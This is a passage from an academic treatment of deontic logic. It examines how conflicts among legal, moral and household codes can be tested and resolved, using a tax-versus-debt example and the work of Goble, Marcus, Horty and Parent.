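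Your question to the lawyer and the friend, about what you ought to do when you can afford only one payment, raises the same difficulty. You had already heard about the legal and moral ideals, and you had no third set in mind. Carr is sceptical of intuitions about the all-things-considered "ought" of ethics papers, which she regards as a philosopher's invention. Her warning about technical terms is fair, but people who have never read philosophy ask your question too. A defender of the theory can say that context supplies either your own aims or whatever ideals you would settle on after reflection. In the first case, the question is about your aims, which may not be what you wanted to know. In the second, nobody in the conversation can yet say which worlds are good.

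The rule that leads from ideals to good worlds stays the same in all these cases, much as "I" always refers to whoever is speaking, but it places almost no limit on which worlds count as good. For any of the fifteen non-empty sets of worlds in the running example, if all four worlds are open and the only ideal is the proposition true at exactly the worlds in that set, the rule selects that set. The meaning of "ought" is therefore fixed in one respect, as a procedure for finding the good worlds, but knowing the procedure isn't enough to know whether to pay the tax.

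## How to test whether codes are coherent with one another

Giving each code its own index lets us describe a conflict between codes without contradicting ourselves, but it may still be impossible to do everything the codes require. Whether it is possible depends on how their sets of good worlds are related. The tests in this section compare those sets, starting with the weakest comparison. We fix a standpoint w throughout and write G_i for G_i(w).

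### Internal consistency

A code i is internally consistent if G_i is not empty. We assumed this when we defined the indexed family. To test it, we have to drop the assumption and start from a list of norms, as Woleński did, but allow for lists that no world satisfies.

A code is internally consistent exactly when it requires both A and ¬A for no proposition A. As with axiom D, this is because no good world can satisfy both requirements, and without good worlds everything is obligatory. The law, morality and the household rule each have two good worlds, so all three are consistent.

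Von Wright reached the same test by thinking about lawmakers. According to Payette's *Normative Inconsistency* (2017), he held that rational lawmakers intend people to be able to follow their norms, and he called a set of norms consistent if it is "followable". A set of obligations is followable if people can fulfil all of them together. A code that requires you both to pay the tax and not to pay it fails this test, although Op and O¬p don't contradict each other in ordinary logic, where the contradictory of Op is ¬Op. An accurate description of an inconsistent code can therefore itself be consistent.

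### Joint compliance

Two codes allow joint compliance if G_i and G_j overlap, so that at least one world is good by both. If every set of worlds counts as a proposition, two codes fail this test exactly when one requires some proposition and the other requires its negation.

Suppose first that code i requires A and code j requires ¬A. At a world good by both codes, A would have to be both true and false, so there is no such world. Now suppose that no world is good by both codes. Let A be the proposition true at exactly the worlds in G_i. Then A is true throughout G_i and false throughout G_j, so i requires A and j requires ¬A.

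Only the second half of the proof uses the assumption about propositions. In the running example, every set of worlds even has its own sentence, because p and q distinguish all four worlds. But suppose we split w1 into a world where you make both payments in cash and a world where you make both by card. If only the cash world is good under one code and only the card world is good under another, nobody can comply with both. No sentence built from p and q distinguishes these two worlds, so anyone who checks only those sentences will miss the conflict.

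Conflicts can also be easy to miss when the vocabulary is rich enough. Of the 225 ways to assign good worlds to the law and morality in the four-world example, 50 leave them with no good world in common. In 18 of these 50, neither code requires a payment that the other forbids. For example, the law might require you to make both payments or neither, while morality requires you to make exactly one. Each code then leaves each payment optional, and they conflict only over the combination.

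You can comply with three or more codes jointly exactly when some world is good by all of them. In the running example, the law and morality share w1, the law and the household rule share w2, and morality and the household rule share w3, but no world is in all three sets. You can obey any two of the codes, but only by breaking the third, so checking the codes only in pairs would miss the conflict among all three.

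The conflict appears between two codes only if we first combine the law and morality into one. The combined code's only good world is w1, so it requires p ∧ q, which the household rule forbids.

Checking groups of three isn't enough for four codes either. Suppose there are four worlds and each code excludes a different one. Any three codes then share a world, but all four share none. The same construction works for any number of codes if there are at least as many worlds, so checking groups of a fixed size is not always enough.

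### Entailment and permission

Code i entails code j if G_i lies within G_j, so that anyone who complies with i also complies with j. This holds exactly when i requires everything that j requires, by the argument given for the axiom O_L A → O_M A.

If an internally consistent code entails another, you can obey both, because every world that is good by the first is also good by the second. The reverse doesn't hold. World w1 is good by both the law and morality, but neither entails the other, since w2 is only legally good and w3 is only morally good. The household rule doesn't entail either of them, and neither of them entails it. All three codes entail a weaker code that requires you to make at least one payment. So codes that you can't obey together may still share an important requirement.

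A permission conflict occurs when one code permits something that another forbids. Code i permits something that j forbids exactly when G_i is not a subset of G_j. Suppose i permits A and j forbids it. Then A is true at some world v in G_i and false throughout G_j, so v is not in G_j. Conversely, if some world v is in G_i but not in G_j, let A be the proposition that is true only at v. Then i permits A and j forbids it.

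Two codes are therefore free of permission conflicts in both directions only if they have exactly the same good worlds. This is too much to expect of different codes. The law permits you to pay the tax without repaying your friend, which morality forbids, but you can comply with both codes by making both payments.

According to Payette, von Wright counted a code as unfollowable if it requires something and also permits you not to do it. Von Wright thought a coherent code should describe a possible state of affairs in which "no obligation is ever neglected and everything permitted is sometimes the case", so it isn't enough to do what the code requires and leave the permission unused. Two codes meet this standard together only if you can use each permission in either code without breaking any rule of the other.

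If permission is just the absence of prohibition, only codes with the same good worlds can meet that standard. The standard makes more sense for permissions that an authority has expressly granted, the strong permissions of Åqvist's system. A statute that requires a payment in one section and expressly permits you to withhold it in another is badly drafted. It is less clear that anything is wrong when the law expressly permits something immoral, since a legislature may have good reasons not to enforce every moral duty.

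### When circumstances create the conflict

The law and morality allow joint compliance because w1 is good by both. But w1 doesn't help you if you can afford only one payment, because it is then no longer open. The feasibility test therefore counts only open worlds. Two codes pass it at w if at least one world that is open from w is good by both.

| Codes | Shared good worlds | Shared good worlds if you can afford only one payment |
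|---|---|---|
| Law and morality | w1 | none |
| Law and household rule | w2 | w2 |
| Morality and household rule | w3 | w3 |
| All three | none | none |

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that conflicts like the one in the first row don't show that anything is wrong with the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* quotes her as blaming the facts instead, because "the circumstances of the world conspire against us." Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if they are all true in some possible world. By analogy, Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is a possible world where people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. The law and morality are consistent in this sense, because in some worlds you always have enough money for both payments.

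Marcus's definition requires only that people *can* obey the rules, not that they do. Her reason, which Payette quotes, is that people may break a rule through their own failings or because circumstances leave them no choice. If consistency required a world where everyone does everything they ought to do, it would require perfect people as well as favourable circumstances. But her definition does require that people be able to obey the rules in all the circumstances of the world in question. Payette agrees that a single favourable moment shouldn't be enough, since it might be the only one in which anyone can obey the code.

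Consistency in Marcus's sense may not help someone who faces a conflict very much. In *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, McConnell (1988) gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The two rules are consistent because there are possible worlds where clients never lie in court, but a lawyer whose client has just lied still can't follow both.

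McConnell therefore distinguishes consistency from "harmony", which a moral theory has if it never generates dilemmas. In terms of worlds, harmony means passing the feasibility test in every possible circumstance. The law and morality together lack harmony, because you might be short of money. Marcus thought it unreasonable to demand harmony of any moral code. Even a code with a single principle can lead to conflict, as when you owe money to two friends and can repay only one.

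Some requirements fall between consistency and harmony. Payette describes the work of the logician Charles Hamblin, who called a situation a "quandary" if every action available to a person breaks a rule. Some codes never lead anyone into a quandary, while others lead to quandaries that people can avoid by making the right series of choices. Suppose you could afford both the tax and the debt in April by saving from January onwards. You can then obey both the law and morality, but if you spend the money in March, you will be in a quandary when both payments fall due.

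Marcus argued from cases like this that people have a further duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas are rare. In a 1996 paper, she conceded that this principle is burdensome and goes beyond what morality strictly requires, since a rich life may involve commitments that can conflict.

Standard deontic logic can produce a contradiction when a single code requires two payments and you don't have the money for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the argument. Suppose the code requires you to pay your tax (p) and repay your friend (q), but you can't do both. Then if you repay your friend, you necessarily leave the tax unpaid. If the code also requires whatever its requirements make unavoidable, O¬p follows from Oq, and axiom D rules out having both Op and O¬p. With two codes, the indices prevent this contradiction. In her later paper,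 Marcus rejects both D and the principle that carries obligation from q to ¬p.

If the indices stand for people instead of codes, the tests apply to people who share a moral theory. McConnell considers universal egoism, on which everyone ought to do whatever most advances their own interests. Suppose two people would each benefit most from being the sole owner of a certain piece of land. No possible world contains two sole owners of the same land, so their obligations fail the joint compliance test.

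One of McConnell's utilitarian examples fails only the feasibility test. Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter the same kind of doll, and neither knows about the other's promise. As far as each can foresee, buying the doll would have the best consequences, but the shop has only one left. In a world with two dolls, both parents could do what they ought to do. McConnell thinks such conflicts are less serious for a moral theory than conflicts within one person's obligations. "Ought implies can" concerns what a person can choose, and neither Sally nor Frank can choose for both of them.

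### Measuring overlap

Some codes agree on more than others. We could measure how compatible two codes are by taking the worlds that are good by at least one of them and finding the proportion that are good by both. For the law and morality, this is one world out of three.

The answer, however, depends on how finely we divide the worlds. Suppose we again split w1 into a cash world and a card world, and both the law and morality permit either way of paying. The two codes now share two worlds out of four, so their overlap has risen from a third to a half, although neither code has changed. If we split w1 into k worlds, the proportion becomes k/(k + 2), which approaches 1 as k grows. If we instead split w2 and w3 into k worlds each, it becomes 1/(2k + 1), which approaches 0.

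The earlier tests don't have this problem. As long as the codes ignore the difference between the new worlds, splitting a world doesn't change whether an overlap is empty or whether one set lies within another. We could fix the measure by giving each world a weight and dividing that weight among its parts whenever we split it. But the codes don't determine the weights. If the weights are probabilities, for example, the measure depends partly on how likely you are to make each payment.

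Counting conflicting norms is no better, because the count depends on how we list the norms. Suppose one code requires you to pay the tax and repay your friend, and another forbids both payments. The second code conflicts with two norms if we list the requirements separately, but with only one if we combine them.

### Von Wright's perfection properties

A set of good worlds also hides some defects in the original list of norms. Completeness and consistency, which von Wright came to treat as demands on codes, are among the properties he called "perfection properties". A code that lacks some of them may still be in force. Žarnić's *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities* develops this idea with two lists, one of what the code requires and one of the negations of everything it expressly permits. For example, if a code expressly permits you not to repay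 your friend, "you repay your friend" goes on the second list.

| Property | What it means for a code |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency | It never requires both A and ¬A |
| External consistency | It never requires A while permitting ¬A |
| Closure | It requires whatever follows logically from its requirements |
| Completeness, or "gaplessness" | For every A, it either requires A or permits ¬A |

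A system is externally consistent if no proposition is on both lists, and complete if every proposition is on at least one. Žarnić proves that all theorems of SDL without nested operators describe a system with these properties, so the theorems give lawmakers a standard to aim for.

Once we replace a code with its good worlds, internal consistency is the only property left to test. The truth conditions for O guarantee closure, and defining P as ¬O¬ guarantees external consistency and completeness. If a code requires you to repay your friend and also permits you not to, Woleński's function leaves out the permission, so the good worlds don't show the inconsistency. Finding it requires checking the code's two lists, of what it requires and what it permits.

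How lawmakers fill gaps also affects whether codes are compatible. Suppose two towns each have only the rule that you must make at least one of the two payments, and neither expressly permits anything. If both adopt the principle that everything not forbidden is permitted, their codes have the same good worlds, w1, w2 and w3. If they instead adopt the principle that everything not permitted is forbidden, they have to make further choices, because they can't forbid both paying the tax and not paying it. Žarnić shows that different choices lead to different codes. One town may require both payments, so only w1 is good, while the other forbids the tax payment and requires you to repay your friend, so only w3 is good. Nobody could then comply with both codes, even though the towns started with the same rule and principle. Žarnić concludes that the stricter principle is not a rational choice for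 lawmakers who have one ideal state of affairs in mind.

### Finding conflicts by inheritance

In practice, nobody can list all the worlds that are good by a long code. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) instead looks for conflicts between individual norms, using the inheritance rule of SDL. Under this rule, obligations extend to more general acts, and prohibitions to more specific ones. If you must help cook, you must cook, and if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables.

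For one obligation and one prohibition, this method agrees with the joint compliance test. Suppose one norm requires A and another forbids B. A world satisfies both norms if A is true and B is false there, so no world satisfies both exactly when A entails B. The two norms therefore conflict exactly when doing what one requires always involves doing what the other forbids.

| Obligation | Prohibition | Conflict? |
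|---|---|---|
| Help cook vegetables | Cooking vegetables | Yes |
| Cook | Cooking vegetables | No, you can cook something else |
| Help cook | Cooking vegetables | No, you can help cook something else |

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact, often treat all three cases as conflicts. A standard solution is to give priority to the more specific norm. Olson and colleagues call this strategy a "red herring", because the cases where it seems to work contain no conflict. Their calculus also accounts for when each norm applies, so "You must help cook on Monday" and "you cannot help cook in the morning" conflict only on Monday morning.

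The calculus has no rule for combining two obligations, so it would miss the conflict between the law, morality and the household rule. You have a duty to pay the tax and a duty to repay your friend, but the calculus never derives a duty to do both, and doing both is what the household rule forbids. The calculus also covers only the norms of a single person or institution, and Olson and colleagues leave merging the norms of different people and institutions to future work.

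### Mutual support and shared purpose

A code can pass most of these tests most easily by demanding very little. A code that permits everything allows joint compliance with any internally consistent code, and every code entails it. Žarnić points out that such a code even has all of von Wright's perfection properties. McConnell similarly imagines a morality that requires only silence and celibacy. It would never set people against one another, but it leaves out most of the duties we think people have.

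The rules of a chess club and the tax law are compatible mainly because they are unrelated. Other rules support one another. For example, if one code requires employers to record working hours and another requires them to pay for overtime, the records make the payments easier to enforce, and both rules protect workers. If we reinterpret p as "your employer records your hours" and q as "your employer pays you for overtime", these two codes have the same good worlds as the law and morality in the tax example. A test that uses only the sets of good worlds therefore can't detect that the employment rules have a common purpose.

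The sets of good worlds also leave out explanations. "Pay what you owe" is a single principle that explains both the duty to pay the tax and the duty to repay your friend. A list that just states the two duties has the same good world, w1, but doesn't explain why they belong together. Nair suggests that the formal features of a theory can be evidence of its explanatory power, simplicity and coherence. This seems right about how people formulate a code, but the set of good worlds doesn't preserve that formulation.

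*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) holds that a coherent moral theory must also be able to settle every conflict between its principles, for example by ranking them, weighting them or providing a decision procedure. On this view, the law and morality in the tax example don't yet form a coherent whole, even though w1 is good according to both. When you can't afford both payments, their sets of good worlds don't determine whether w2 or w3 is better.

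## What ought to be done when codes conflict

Suppose the law, morality and the household rule from the running example all apply to you. The law requires you to pay the tax, morality requires you to repay your friend, and the household rule requires you to make exactly one of these payments. You can obey any two of the codes but not all three. You will end up in one of the four worlds whatever you do, so you may want a single verdict on which one it should be.

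### Some code or every code

Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, starts with a single ranking of worlds and the following truth condition:

OA is true if A is true at some world and at every world at least as good as that one.

Such a world marks a threshold for A, since A is true in every world at least as good. The condition doesn't require that there be a best world. If a ranking has only two levels, with the good worlds on top and the others below, the condition amounts to A being true in all the good worlds.

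Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, then allows several rankings at once, one for each normative standard, and calls the result a multiplex model. For example, one ranking might represent federal law and another the rules of a game. If someone says that A ought to be the case without mentioning a standard, there are two general things they could mean:

- O_e A: at least one standard requires A. Goble calls this the "indefinite" sense.
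- O_a A: every standard requires A. He calls this the "definite" or "core" sense.

In the running example, the two senses give different results.

| Sentence | Codes that require it | Some code (O_e) | Every code (O_a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | law | true | false |
| q | morality | true | false |
| p ∧ q | none | false | false |
| ¬(p ∧ q) | household rule | true | false |
| p ∨ q | all three | true | true |

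O_a A is true when A holds at every world that is good by at least one code. Here those worlds are w1, w2 and w3, so apart from tautologies, the only thing every code requires is that you make at least one payment. This is the modest "ought all things considered" that Sagdahl accepts.

O_a requires whatever is true at every world that is good by at least one code. It is easily confused with a second proposal, which requires whatever is true at every world that is good by all the codes. In the example there are no worlds of the second kind, so the second proposal would make everything obligatory. Adding a code can only add to the worlds that are good by at least one code, so O_a may come to require less. But it can only remove worlds that are good by all the codes, so the second proposal may come to require more, and it requires everything once no such worlds are left.

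Agglomeration fails on the "some code" reading. O_e p and O_e q are both true, but no code requires both payments, and the household rule forbids making both. Axiom D holds in this example because any two of the codes share a good world, so no code requires what another forbids. If your household had banned the tax payment outright, O_e p and O_e ¬p would both have been true.

Goble gives complete axioms for the two operators. If every ranking is reflexive and transitive and makes all its worlds comparable, the logic of O_a is SDL and the logic of O_e is a weaker one that he calls P. In P, the inheritance rule holds, tautologies are obligatory and contradictions are never obligatory, but agglomeration and D fail. A further axiom connects the operators. If every code requires p → q and some code requires p, then some code requires q, because the code that requires p also requires p → q.

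*Multiplex semantics for deontic logic* (2000) points out that obligations can conflict when a single standard is incoherent, as well as when two standards disagree. The forgotten tax statute creates a conflict of the first kind, and Goble's truth condition handles it well if we let some worlds be incomparable. Suppose the law ranks w1 and w2 as equally good, and likewise w3 and w4, but doesn't compare the first pair with the second. Then Op is true, since you pay the tax at w1 and at w2, the only other world as good as w1. O¬p is true for the same reason, starting from w3. But neither Oq nor O¬q is true, because each world is ranked equal to one that differs from it over the debt. A lawyer would likewise say that the law contradicts itself about the tax and requires nothing about your friend.

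### Can obligations still combine?

In a later handbook chapter, *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013), Goble explains why a logic of conflicting obligations can't keep agglomeration as it is. Agglomeration takes us from Op and O¬p to O(p ∧ ¬p). Since a contradiction implies everything, inheritance then makes everything obligatory.

However, dropping agglomeration altogether blocks some inferences that seem valid. The philosopher John Horty uses an example that goes back to van Fraassen's 1973 paper. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight in the army. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service. But if one premise comes from the law and the other from Smith's religion, no single code requires alternative service, so the conclusion can be false in the "some code" sense.

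An obvious compromise is to combine two obligations only if it is possible to fulfil both. Smith's case passes this test, but the compromise brings back a result nearly as bad as before:

1. Suppose Op and O¬p are both true, and r is anything possible.
2. By inheritance, O(p ∨ r) and O(¬p ∨ r) are true.
3. You can fulfil both of these by making r true, so they combine.
4. "p or r, and not-p or r" is equivalent to r, so r is obligatory.

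One conflict over the tax would therefore make every possible act obligatory. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan 2000) prevents this by first combining obligations that are jointly possible, and only then drawing weaker conclusions from the result. Smith's argument follows this order, whereas the derivation above weakens the obligations before combining them. Goble objects that the order in which we reason shouldn't affect what must be true given the premises.

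"Adaptive" logics are more flexible because they let you combine obligations provisionally and withdraw the conclusion if the premises turn out to imply a conflict. If the law and morality are your only codes, you can combine p and q and conclude that you ought to make both payments. Once the household rule is also a premise, you have to withdraw that conclusion. The logic also blocks combining the household rule with the law or with morality, so you are left with three separate requirements and no verdict.

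One can also keep agglomeration and change the underlying logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. Relevant logics do this by requiring the premises of an inference to bear on its conclusion. Standefer's *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered* (2026) criticises Goble's earlier relevant systems and proposes alternatives. But such logics also have to give up the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", a difficulty Goble discusses. Smith's argument depends on that inference, so keeping agglomeration isn't enough to save it.

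### The largest compatible groups

Van Fraassen's 1973 paper also suggested a different approach, which Horty and Hansen later developed. You start from the norms themselves and work out which of them you can follow together. For whole codes, this means finding the largest compatible groups. A group is compatible if you can follow all its codes together, and it is one of the largest if adding any other code would make it incompatible.

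| Largest compatible group | Shared good world | What the group requires |
|---|---|---|
| Law and morality | w1 | make both payments |
| Law and household rule | w2 | pay only the tax |
| Morality and household rule | w3 | repay only your friend |

A cautious policy accepts only what every group supports, which here is that you make at least one payment. A bold policy accepts whatever any group supports. You then ought to make both payments, you ought to pay only the tax, and you ought to repay only your friend. The bold policy makes fourteen of the sixteen propositions about the four worlds obligatory, all except the contradiction and the proposition that you make neither payment. The fourteen include both p and ¬p, although no code forbids paying the tax.

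With all three codes, the cautious policy gives the same result as "every code", but the two can differ. If only the law and morality apply to you, they form a single group, and the cautious policy requires you to make both payments. That seemed the obvious result earlier, although neither code required both payments, and "every code" failed to give it. If you can afford only one payment, w1 is no longer open, each code forms its own group, and the cautious policy requires you to make exactly one payment. The policy therefore uses the overlap between codes when there is one, and doesn't make everything obligatory when there isn't.

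Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, defends the cautious verdict. He accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but thinks you are then obliged only to satisfy one side or the other. Goble discusses an example of Marcus's in which twins need rescuing and you can save only one. On Brink's view, you ought to save one twin or the other, but it is not the case that you ought to save either one in particular. People who believe in genuine dilemmas will prefer the bold policy, on which you ought to save each. The bold policy may describe your predicament better, but the cautious one is more useful for deciding what to do, because you can follow it.

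The case for an "or" obligation can be indirect. When you can afford only one payment, the law supports making at least one because it requires the tax, and morality supports the same conclusion because it requires the repayment. Logicians call a conclusion "floating" if every group supports it but for different reasons. *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of that year's DEON conference, includes a paper on floating conclusions and another on deriving an all-things-considered "ought" from reasons.

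The groups also depend on what we count as a single norm. In another of Goble's examples, Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service. He also ought not to pay federal taxes but to volunteer to help the homeless. Suppose the first demand comes from the law and the second from his religion. If we count each code as a single norm, the two are incompatible, so each is a group by itself. The cautious policy then does not require Roberts to register or to volunteer, although neither code forbids him to do both.

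Horty suggests splitting such demands into their parts first. Every largest group then includes both registering and volunteering, and only the taxes remain in dispute. This result is more sensible, but it requires knowing how the norms are written. As with repealing a norm, a set of good worlds doesn't show where to make the split.

### Ranking the codes

If some codes take priority over others, you can build up a group by starting with the most important code and going down the list, adding each code if it is compatible with all those you have already accepted. The three codes can be ordered in six ways.

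| Order of importance | Codes you keep | World |
|---|---|---|
| law, morality, household rule | law and morality | w1 |
| morality, law, household rule | law and morality | w1 |
| law, household rule, morality | law and household rule | w2 |
| household rule, law, morality | law and household rule | w2 |
| morality, household rule, law | morality and household rule | w3 |
| household rule, morality, law | morality and household rule | w3 |

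Any two of the codes are compatible, so the verdict depends only on which code comes last. You can get any verdict except w4 by changing that code.

A simpler method would drop every code that conflicts with a more important one. In the example, this method drops nothing, because no two of the codes conflict, so you are still left with three codes that you can't obey together. In other cases it drops too much. Suppose the household rule forbids both payments and ranks below the law but above morality. The simpler method drops the household rule because it conflicts with the law, and then drops morality because it conflicts with the household rule. But once you have set the household rule aside, it is no reason to ignore morality. The step-by-step method correctly keeps both the law and morality.

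You may not know the complete order. Goble's chapter, drawing on Hansen and Horty, considers every way of completing it and accepts only what all of them support. Suppose you know only that the law outranks morality. The household rule can then be ranked in three ways. One leads to w1 and the other two lead to w2, so you ought to pay the tax, but repaying your friend is optional. This kind of "ought" obeys all the principles of SDL, including D and agglomeration, even when the codes conflict.

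In his multiplex models, Goble ranks standards for a different purpose. He has in mind cases where one body of law is superior to another, or where one person in a hierarchy outranks another. He adds a connective, A ≤ B, which means that B is at least as obligatory as A:

A ≤ B is true if, for every standard that requires A, some standard ranked at least as high requires B.

Suppose the law ranks above morality, and morality above the household rule. Then paying the tax is more obligatory than repaying your friend, and repaying your friend is more obligatory than not making both payments. Making both payments comes last, even though the step-by-step method recommends it for this order. No single code requires both payments, so p ∧ q ≤ A is trivially true for every A. In particular, making both payments is less obligatory than not making both. Goble's connective compares the authority behind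 individual requirements, so this result isn't a mistake in his logic, but it means that you can't decide what to do by picking the most obligatory option.

### Exceptions and unresolved conflicts

Some conflicts arise because one rule is an exception to another, and resolving these doesn't require ranking the codes. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent uses Horty's example about table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, and you ought to put your napkin on your lap. But if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. By default, you would apply both general rules to asparagus. When you learn of the exception, you should stop applying the rule about fingers to asparagus but keep the one about napkins.

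Hansson's ranking semantics gives an odd result here. You don't eat with your fingers in any of the best worlds, but you do in all of the best worlds where you are served asparagus. So you aren't served asparagus in any of the best worlds, which means that you ought not to be served it. Horty thinks being served asparagus shouldn't force anyone to consider non-ideal worlds.

Parent uses two orderings of the worlds. The ideality ordering compares worlds by the obligations people violate there, but doesn't count a general rule as violated where a more specific rule overrides it, so eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating something else with a fork. The normality ordering compares worlds by how closely they fit expectations, such as that people don't normally eat asparagus. To decide whether you ought to do B if A, Parent compares the most normal worlds where A holds and you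 do B with the most normal worlds where A holds and you don't. You ought to do B if, for some world in the first group, no world in the second group is at least as good. The general ban on eating with your fingers stays in force because the most normal meals don't include asparagus, whether or not you use your fingers, so using your fingers at them breaks the rule. But being served asparagus isn't forbidden, because at some of the most normal meals with asparagus you break no rule, and those meals are as good as any meal without it.

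The same semantics allows conflicts where neither rule overrides the other. Suppose we treat what each of the three codes requires as a single obligation and ignore normality. Then one world is at least as good as another if every obligation you violate in the first is one you also violate in the second.

| World | Obligations you violate |
|---|---|
| w1 | the household's |
| w2 | morality's |
| w3 | the law's |
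| w4 | all three |

The worlds w1, w2 and w3 all rank above w4 but are incomparable with one another. Without any assumptions about normality, Parent's truth condition reduces to Goble's threshold condition. It then gives the bold verdict that making both payments, paying only the tax and repaying only your friend are each obligatory. Making both payments, for example, is obligatory because no other world is as good as w1. With the same ordering, Hansson's truth condition gives the cautious verdict that only what holds at all three top worlds is obligatory.

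Parent proves that the connection with the cautious policy holds in every model that contains a world for each consistent description. Once he has written the exceptions into the norms, the best worlds are exactly those where people follow every norm in one of the largest compatible groups. In the example, people who disagree about the two policies can therefore agree on how good every world is while disagreeing about what it takes for "ought" to be true.

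Neither truth condition selects one of w1, w2 and w3, and the rule about exceptions doesn't help, because none of the three requirements is an exception to another. Parent considers a method for resolving conflicts by priority the most important extension, but leaves it to future work. He thinks a key problem is how to connect the priorities among obligations with the ideality ordering of worlds.

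### Where the ranking comes from

Given a complete ranking of internally consistent codes, you can work out the verdict mechanically. But the logic doesn't determine which of the six rankings to use. Counting the codes you obey doesn't help either, since you obey exactly two at each of w1, w2 and w3.

Sometimes a code provides part of the ranking. A constitution can establish that it takes priority over ordinary statutes, and both may be part of the same legal system. The law can less easily establish that it outranks morality, since, as Copp pointed out, any standard can come first by its own criteria. Anyone who wants to settle the matter from outside both codes needs an ought above all codes. If McPherson and Plunkett are right that authoritative normative concepts may conflict, there may be more than one such ought, and they may rank the codes differently. McPherson and Plunkett discuss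 two replies, that one of these concepts is the best candidate for authority and that the norms the candidates pick out don't deeply conflict. Either reply would require an argument about authority, which none of the logics supplies.

Ranking whole codes may also be too crude. In a familiar example that Goble discusses, you have promised to meet a friend but come across the victims of an accident, and you ought to help them instead. He thinks this is more because the duty to help outweighs the duty to meet your friend in this situation than because helping people always matters more than keeping promises. The same goes for the law and morality. If the tax is trivial and your friend needs the money for medicine, you should probably repay your friend first. If you owe your friend the price of a coffee and could go to prison over the tax, you should probably pay the tax. No fixed order of the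 two codes gives both answers. You would have to rank the particular obligations in each case, and to do that you must already have decided which matters more.
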